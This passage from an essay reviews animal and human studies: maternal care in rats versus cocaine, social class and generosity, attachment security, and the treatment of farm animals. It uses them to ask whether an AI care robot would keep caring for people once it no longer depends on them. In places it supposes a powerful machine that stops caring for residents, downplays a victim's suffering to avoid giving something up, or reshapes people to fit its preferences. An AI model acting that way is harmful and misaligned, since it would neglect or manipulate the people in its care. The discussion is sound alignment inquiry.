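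Researchers also know much less about helping that doesn't begin with distress. *In search of prosociality in rodents* reviewed 80 studies, and all 37 that used a helping task involved something unpleasant, such as a trap, a pool or an electric shock. If a rat also has a calmer motive to help another rat, these tasks probably wouldn't reveal it. An agent that felt no distress might still help from such a motive, as people do when they bring a contented friend a present.

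### Pups or cocaine

A mother rat's care for her pups is one of the clearest examples of a built-in social drive. Cocaine stimulates her brain's reward system directly, without her doing anything useful. Experiments that set pups against cocaine test how well the drive to care holds up when an easier source of reward is available. This is closer to the problem of tampering than to the problem of secured needs.

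*Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli* describes a recent version of this method. Four days after giving birth, each mother explores a box with two different compartments, and the researchers check that the mothers as a group don't prefer either one. Over the next four days, each mother spends one session a day with pups in one compartment and another on cocaine in the other. The researchers then let her move freely between the compartments, with neither pups nor cocaine present, and measure where she spends her time.

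Mattson and colleagues (2001) made this comparison at different times after birth. About a week after giving birth, mothers tended to choose the place they associated with pups, but later in the nursing period they tended to choose the one they associated with cocaine. A caring drive can therefore outweigh direct stimulation of the reward system, but in these animals it did so only for a while.

The change probably has more to do with the mother than with the drug. A week-old rat pup is blind and can't feed itself, but within about two more weeks it can live without milk. A mother whose drive to care for her pups weakened as they grew would be free to raise another litter. The more recent study also reports that a region at the front of the brain, the infralimbic cortex, biases new mothers towards their young. The brain seems to give pups extra weight while they are most helpless, so the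 choice may depend on more than which reward is larger.

In rats, the maternal instinct lasts only for a limited time. An engineer who took Hinton's idea of maternal instincts literally, and copied the rat mechanism without finding what controls its timing, might build a machine that also stops caring. That would be a problem in a nursing home, where residents generally need more help as the years pass.

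Cocaine can increase or disrupt maternal care, depending on the dose and timing. *Effects of Cocaine on Maternal Behavior and Neurochemistry*, a review of earlier research, reports that females given cocaine before mating later fetched their pups more quickly and groomed them more. High doses during pregnancy disrupted nest-building and fetching. In one study, mothers fetched their pups and then ignored them. Repeated use also shifts the internal states that a body defends, as homeostatic models of addiction assume.

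A mother's preference for a compartment doesn't show that she would abandon her litter. The mothers chose where to sit in an empty box, and their choice didn't deprive any pup of food. They also didn't choose to take the drug, because the researchers injected it. The experiment measures what an animal wants after someone else has stimulated its reward system, while the argument that a rational agent would protect its goals is about what the agent would choose beforehand. A rat can't consider in advance how cocaine would affect its interest in its pups.

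## Observations of people with wealth, power and security

Money is closer to the care robot's upgrade than to a painkiller, because it removes some of the need for help, while a painkiller dulls pain but leaves the body as easy to injure. Someone with savings, a secure job and a good doctor can get through an illness without asking the neighbours for help. If people are kind mainly because they may need kindness in return, the rich should be less kind than the poor. Psychologists have tested this mostly by comparing social classes, measured by income, education and occupation, or by asking people where they think they stand in society.

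### The case that security makes people selfish

*Having less, giving more* (2010), by Paul Piff and four colleagues, reported four studies in which lower-class people were more generous than upper-class people. They gave a stranger more in a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum. They also favoured giving a larger share of one's salary to charity, trusted a stranger with more points, and gave more of their time to a lab partner who had arrived late. The proposed explanation was that people with little look after others to adapt to a hostile environment. Flynn, in *Those with Less Give More*, suggests that such behaviour may ensure their own needs are met when times are hard. On that reading, they care for others because they depend on them, although the data also suggested that they felt more compassion.

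Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012) studied bad conduct rather than generosity in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. Observers at a Californian junction graded 274 cars from 1 to 5 by how expensive they looked and recorded which drivers cut in before their turn. At a pedestrian crossing, observers graded 152 cars the same way and recorded which drivers failed to stop for a pedestrian. About 12 per cent of drivers cut in, and 35 per cent failed to stop. By the published estimates, each step up in the car's status multiplied the odds of cutting in by about 1.4 and of failing to stop by about 1.5.

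In a laboratory study, some participants compared themselves with people at the bottom of society and others with people at the top. The first group, who were made to feel higher in rank, then took an average of 1.17 sweets from a jar meant for children, while the second group took 0.60 (d = 0.57). Nobody's income had changed, so the study tests the effect of feeling superior more than the effect of being secure.

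Piff and his co-authors argue that resources and independence lead people to put their own interests first and to view greed more favorably. After listing three benefits of greed, lower-class participants were as willing as upper-class ones to cheat at work. The classes may therefore differ more in their habits than in what they are capable of.

Power may have a similar effect. In *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, Gerben van Kleef and colleagues (2008) measured how powerful people felt, then had pairs of strangers tell each other about something that had made them suffer. Listeners who felt more powerful felt less distress and less compassion. They recognised the speaker's emotions as well as other listeners did, but seemed less interested in forming a bond. This is roughly what the pessimist in Byrnes's debate about unequal power would expect, and it resembles an agent that can still read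 distress but no longer responds to it. However, the study did not give anyone power. It also measured feelings during a conversation rather than help, and the placebo experiments showed that people can feel less and still help almost as much.

### Larger samples

The studies of class have held up badly. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) point out in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* that the four generosity studies had between 81 and 155 participants each. They also cite Gregory Francis, who calculated that the seven studies of unethical conduct, given their size, had only about a 2 per cent chance of all succeeding even if the effects were real. The seven successes therefore suggest some selection, perhaps because failed studies went unpublished.

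Later attempts to reproduce the findings mostly failed. FORRT's *Having less, giving more*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two large preregistered studies from 2020 that found no support for the generosity result. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* repeated both driving studies and did not find the original pattern.

Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, tested 35 claims about class on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. Higher-class participants were slightly less willing to deceive someone in an imagined negotiation, with standardised effects between −0.03 and −0.12. Compassion barely varied with class, and the largest effect was −0.03, in the United States. Higher-class people reported more pride and, outside Switzerland, a stronger sense of entitlement,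 so people can evidently think highly of themselves and still have ordinary concern for others.

Korndörfer and his co-authors had already found the opposite of Piff's pattern in national surveys, mainly from Germany and the United States. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity, volunteer and help in everyday situations. In a trust game with 1,421 players, they trusted strangers more and were more trustworthy. None of the eight studies found higher-class people to be less prosocial.

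Statistics on charity that leave out households that gave nothing can make the poor seem to give a larger share of their income than the rich, because poor households more often give nothing. In one American survey, among households that donated, those with an average income of $10,531 gave 4.3 per cent of it, while those averaging $158,388 gave 2.1 per cent. If, for example, a fifth of the poorer group and four fifths of the richer group donated, the averages over all households would be 0.9 and 1.7 per cent, reversing the order.

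### A letter for somebody else

Surveys rely on what people say about themselves, and the rich may feel more pressure to sound generous. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided this problem by watching people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They put wrongly addressed envelopes through the doors of 360 homes in a Dutch city. Half the homes were expensive, with average household wealth of €2.5 million, and half were cheap, with an average of €27,000.

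A householder could see through the semi-transparent envelope that it held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, with either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. Sending the letter on took about three minutes.

| Contents of the envelope | Returned by poorer households | Returned by richer households |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 27.8% | 76.7% |
| Transfer card | 47.8% | 85.6% |

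The banknote was more tempting to people who needed it, but the gap in return rates was still 38 percentage points for the transfer card, which was worthless to both groups. Some of the gap seems to come from financial pressure. Poorer households' chance of returning a letter fell by about 8 points with each week since payday, while richer households' chance stayed level. Even just after payday, the estimated gap for transfer cards was 31 points.

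The effect of payday fits the coupling formula, in which an agent's own hunger competes with its partner's. A household that is short of money has less attention to spare for a stranger's grandson, and security removes that competition. But the richer households probably also differed in education and status, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of wealth. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, a study of lost letters in city suburbs, linked helping to residents' education and occupation but found no consistent effect of economic resources. If that holds elsewhere, schooling may explain more of the difference than security does.

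### What the pooled studies show

The largest summary so far is *Social class and prosociality* (2025), by Wu and colleagues. It compared the view that poorer people help more because they rely on mutual aid with the view that greater resources help people develop and maintain a prosocial outlook (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025). It combined 1,106 results from 471 studies in 60 societies, with 2.3 million participants. Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.055 to 0.075).

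The effect is tiny. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half of the social class range has about a 52 per cent chance of being more prosocial than the average person. The effect depends on how researchers measure helping, as the following correlations from the article and from *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality* show.

| Studies included | Correlation between class and prosociality |
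|---|---|
| All | 0.065 |
| Behaviour reported by the person or by someone who knows them | 0.104 |
| Behaviour that researchers observed | 0.016 (not significant) |
| Helping in public | 0.065 |
| Helping in private | 0.016 |
| Helping through organisations | 0.082 |
| Helping strangers | 0.015 (not significant) |

The link nearly disappears where people have the least opportunity to boast. Some of the positive result may therefore come from concern for reputation, which an agent that needed nobody's good opinion might lack. The Dutch letter experiment looks like an outlier beside these numbers, with a result equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44 for private, observed help to a stranger. However, comparing only the very rich with the poor exaggerates a correlation, and the experiment covered one kind of help in one city.

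On balance, the evidence is clearly against the claim that comfortable people care less about others. They appear to care about as much as other people do, or very slightly more. There was no good evidence that the wealthy are more selfish, according to an earlier blog post from SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

### Removing dependence in an experiment

Social classes differ in schooling, status and upbringing as well as security, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of security. In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke changed only whether one person depended on another, which is closer to the care robot's upgrade.

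In an online experiment, 958 people received either 50 cents or $2 to divide with a partner who had nothing. Half played the dictator game, in which the partner had no say. The others played an ultimatum game, in which the partner could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Across both amounts, participants who needed their partner's consent offered 52 cents on average, compared with 36 cents from those who didn't (d = 0.40). With $2 to divide, the averages were 80 cents and 55 cents.

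Dependence therefore mattered, but about two thirds of the giving remained without it. The extra 16 cents need not reflect care, because a perfectly selfish player would also offer something to avoid rejection. Avoiding rejection can't explain the other 36 cents, which might come from sympathy, a habit of fairness, or a wish to look decent to the researchers, all motives the participants brought with them.

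Players with more money gave more, 68 cents compared with 20, which Stark and his co-authors count as evidence that resources increase prosocial behaviour. But the richer players gave a smaller share of what they had, 34 per cent compared with 40. They were therefore more generous if generosity is measured by the partner's gain, but not if it is measured by the giver's sacrifice.

Stark and colleagues also reanalysed the behavioural studies in Wu's collection. The correlation between class and helping was 0.10 when people helped at a distance, for example by donating, but only 0.03 when they dealt with the recipient directly. Stark and colleagues suggest that working-class people feel more connected to others, and that meeting someone in need brings this out. Batruch and her co-authors found such a class difference in how people see themselves only in India, so the explanation is doubtful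 even if the pattern is real.

### Feeling safe

Income is an imperfect sign that someone's needs are met, since a rich person can live in fear of losing everything. In *Geographical Differences in Subjective Well-Being Predict Extraordinary Altruism*, Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and Abigail Marsh (2014) looked instead at how well people in each US state felt their lives were going, and at how many had given a kidney to a stranger. Donors undergo surgery and weeks of recovery for someone who may never repay them. Donation was more common in states with higher well-being, even after allowing for other differences between the populations. Well-being also accounted statistically for the link between donation and material advantages such as income.

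Shawn Rhoads, Marsh and colleagues (2021) extended this to 152 countries in *Global Variation in Subjective Well-Being Predicts Seven Forms of Altruism*. The seven forms were giving blood, bone marrow, kidneys and money, volunteering, helping strangers, and treating animals humanely. Countries where people reported better lives tended to have more altruism.

Very few people give a kidney to a stranger, so their satisfaction can hardly have raised the average for a whole state. That makes it less likely that the altruism caused the well-being. But a comparison of populations can't show that the contented residents were the ones who donated. Happier places may also have better hospitals or more trust between strangers.

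In *Attachment, Caregiving, and Altruism* (2005), Mario Mikulincer, Phillip Shaver and colleagues directly changed participants' sense of security by reminding them of someone who made them feel safe, for example by showing them that person's name, sometimes too briefly for them to notice it. The participants then watched a woman perform unpleasant tasks, including handling a tarantula, and could offer to take her place. Those reminded of a safe relationship felt more compassion and were more willing to swap. Experiments with such subtle cues have often proved hard to repeat, so this result needs support beyond these five studies from one team.

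Even if it is right, it may be a bad sign for a self-sufficient machine's care for others. Attachment security is the confidence that somebody will come when you need them, so it involves being comfortable depending on others. In the same research, people with an avoidant attachment style, who prefer to rely on themselves and keep others at a distance, showed less compassion. The upgraded care robot might resemble the secure participants in having no reason to worry, but it also has no one it counts on. The human results don't show which of these would matter more.

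### After the hardship is over

People who have come through a hardship sometimes feel less compassion for others who struggle with it, so a robot's memory of running out of power might not make it more understanding of an exhausted resident. In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren (2015) asked people taking part in a plunge into icy Lake Michigan about a man who had meant to jump in but lost his nerve. Those who had already jumped felt less compassion for him than those still waiting. In another study, people who had got through a spell of unemployment judged an unemployed man who turned to selling drugs more harshly than others did.

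People who had been bullied felt more compassion than others did for a bullied teenager who was coping, but less for one who had lashed out, so past hardship didn't make them unkind in general. The researchers' explanation is that people find it hard to recall how bad a past distress felt and know that they overcame it, so the hardship looks easier than it was and someone who fails to overcome it seems weak.

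Early vulnerability might not leave a machine with lasting sympathy. A care robot might keep an exact record of the times its battery ran flat, whereas human memories fade. But it would also have a record of solving the problem for good. A resident with dementia will never solve hers, and a robot that judged her by its own history could conclude that she isn't trying.

### Pets and farm animals

Differences in power between people are small compared with the difference between people and other animals. Animals can't organise, retaliate or hold anyone to a promise, so their position is roughly that of the weaker species Hume imagined. How people treat animals is the nearest thing to an observation of how creatures with social drives treat others they have no reason to fear.

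People spend heavily on caring for some animals and kill others in very large numbers. According to the American Pet Products Association's 2025 report, 94 million US households had a pet, and Americans spent about $152 billion on pets in 2024. The US also slaughters around 9 billion chickens a year. Worldwide, people have killed more than 80 billion land animals a year for food in the 2020s, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and roughly nine in ten of them were chickens. Many of these animals spend their short lives crowded together in intensive farms.

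People are kinder to pets than to farm animals, even though they need farm animals more. Few dogs still guard a flock, while millions of people rely on farm animals for part of their diet. That reliance gives a farmer a reason to keep a hen alive and laying, but no direct reason to let her move about. The care robot had the same narrow interest in its technician.

Sympathy seems to explain the treatment of pets better, but people also feel some for the animals they eat. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and colleagues found that people attribute less of a mind to animals they consider edible. Meat-eaters also thought a cow or sheep had less of a mind after reading that it would be slaughtered than after reading that it would keep grazing. In a third study, people who expected to eat meat soon lowered their estimate of the animal's mind, and this was associated with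 less discomfort.

Classifying an animal as food can be enough to make people think it less capable of suffering. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) described a tree kangaroo to people who knew nothing about it. Those told that local people ate it thought it could suffer less, whether or not the description said that people killed it.

In the coupling formula, these people lowered their estimate of D_other, probably without noticing. If they had felt nothing for a cow, they would have had no discomfort to avoid. The experiments support the worry that a powerful agent with real sympathy may adjust its view of the victim when helping would mean giving something up. But the studies were small and measured opinions, and many people who think highly of a cow's mind eat beef anyway.

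Affection does not guarantee good treatment. Breeders have produced dogs with flat, babyish faces, which many owners adore but which make it hard for the dogs to breathe. The owners' sympathy is real, but it responds to how the dogs look. Similarly, a machine whose fondness for people depended on certain features might want to produce more of those features.

The European Union has banned barren battery cages for laying hens since 2012, after campaigns by people who had nothing to fear from hens and nothing to gain by protecting them. Concern for animals can therefore restrain powerful people even when they don't depend on those animals. But it has done so slowly, and billions of animals still live in conditions that few people would allow for a pet.

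### What the rich still need

Money is a claim on other people's work, so billionaires depend on surgeons, farmers and engineers as much as anyone does. Wealth removes only their dependence on particular people, such as the neighbour who looks after the children. The care robot that makes its own spare parts is more independent than a billionaire, because it no longer needs even strangers who will work for pay. The poorer Dutch households also had some security, because they lived in a country with social housing and unemployment benefits. Studies of class compare people with somewhat different amounts of security, and nobody in them has all their needs guaranteed.

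Rich people also remain mortal, grew up dependent on someone's care, and keep whatever social drives they were born with. If their kindness comes mainly from those drives rather than from needing others, wealth gives them no reason to lose it, and we would expect class to have the near-zero effect that was observed. This is some encouragement that a machine with a built-in social drive would keep caring about others as it gained power, at least over the modest range of power found among people. People's treatment of farm animals suggests that care can fail when the difference in power is much larger.

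The same evidence provides almost no information about a machine that cares for others only because it depends on them. The right human comparison would be people who feel little or no sympathy and cooperate only because it benefits them, observed before and after they become secure. The studies of class and power don't identify such people, and a change in their behavior would hardly show in an average over thousands of ordinary participants.
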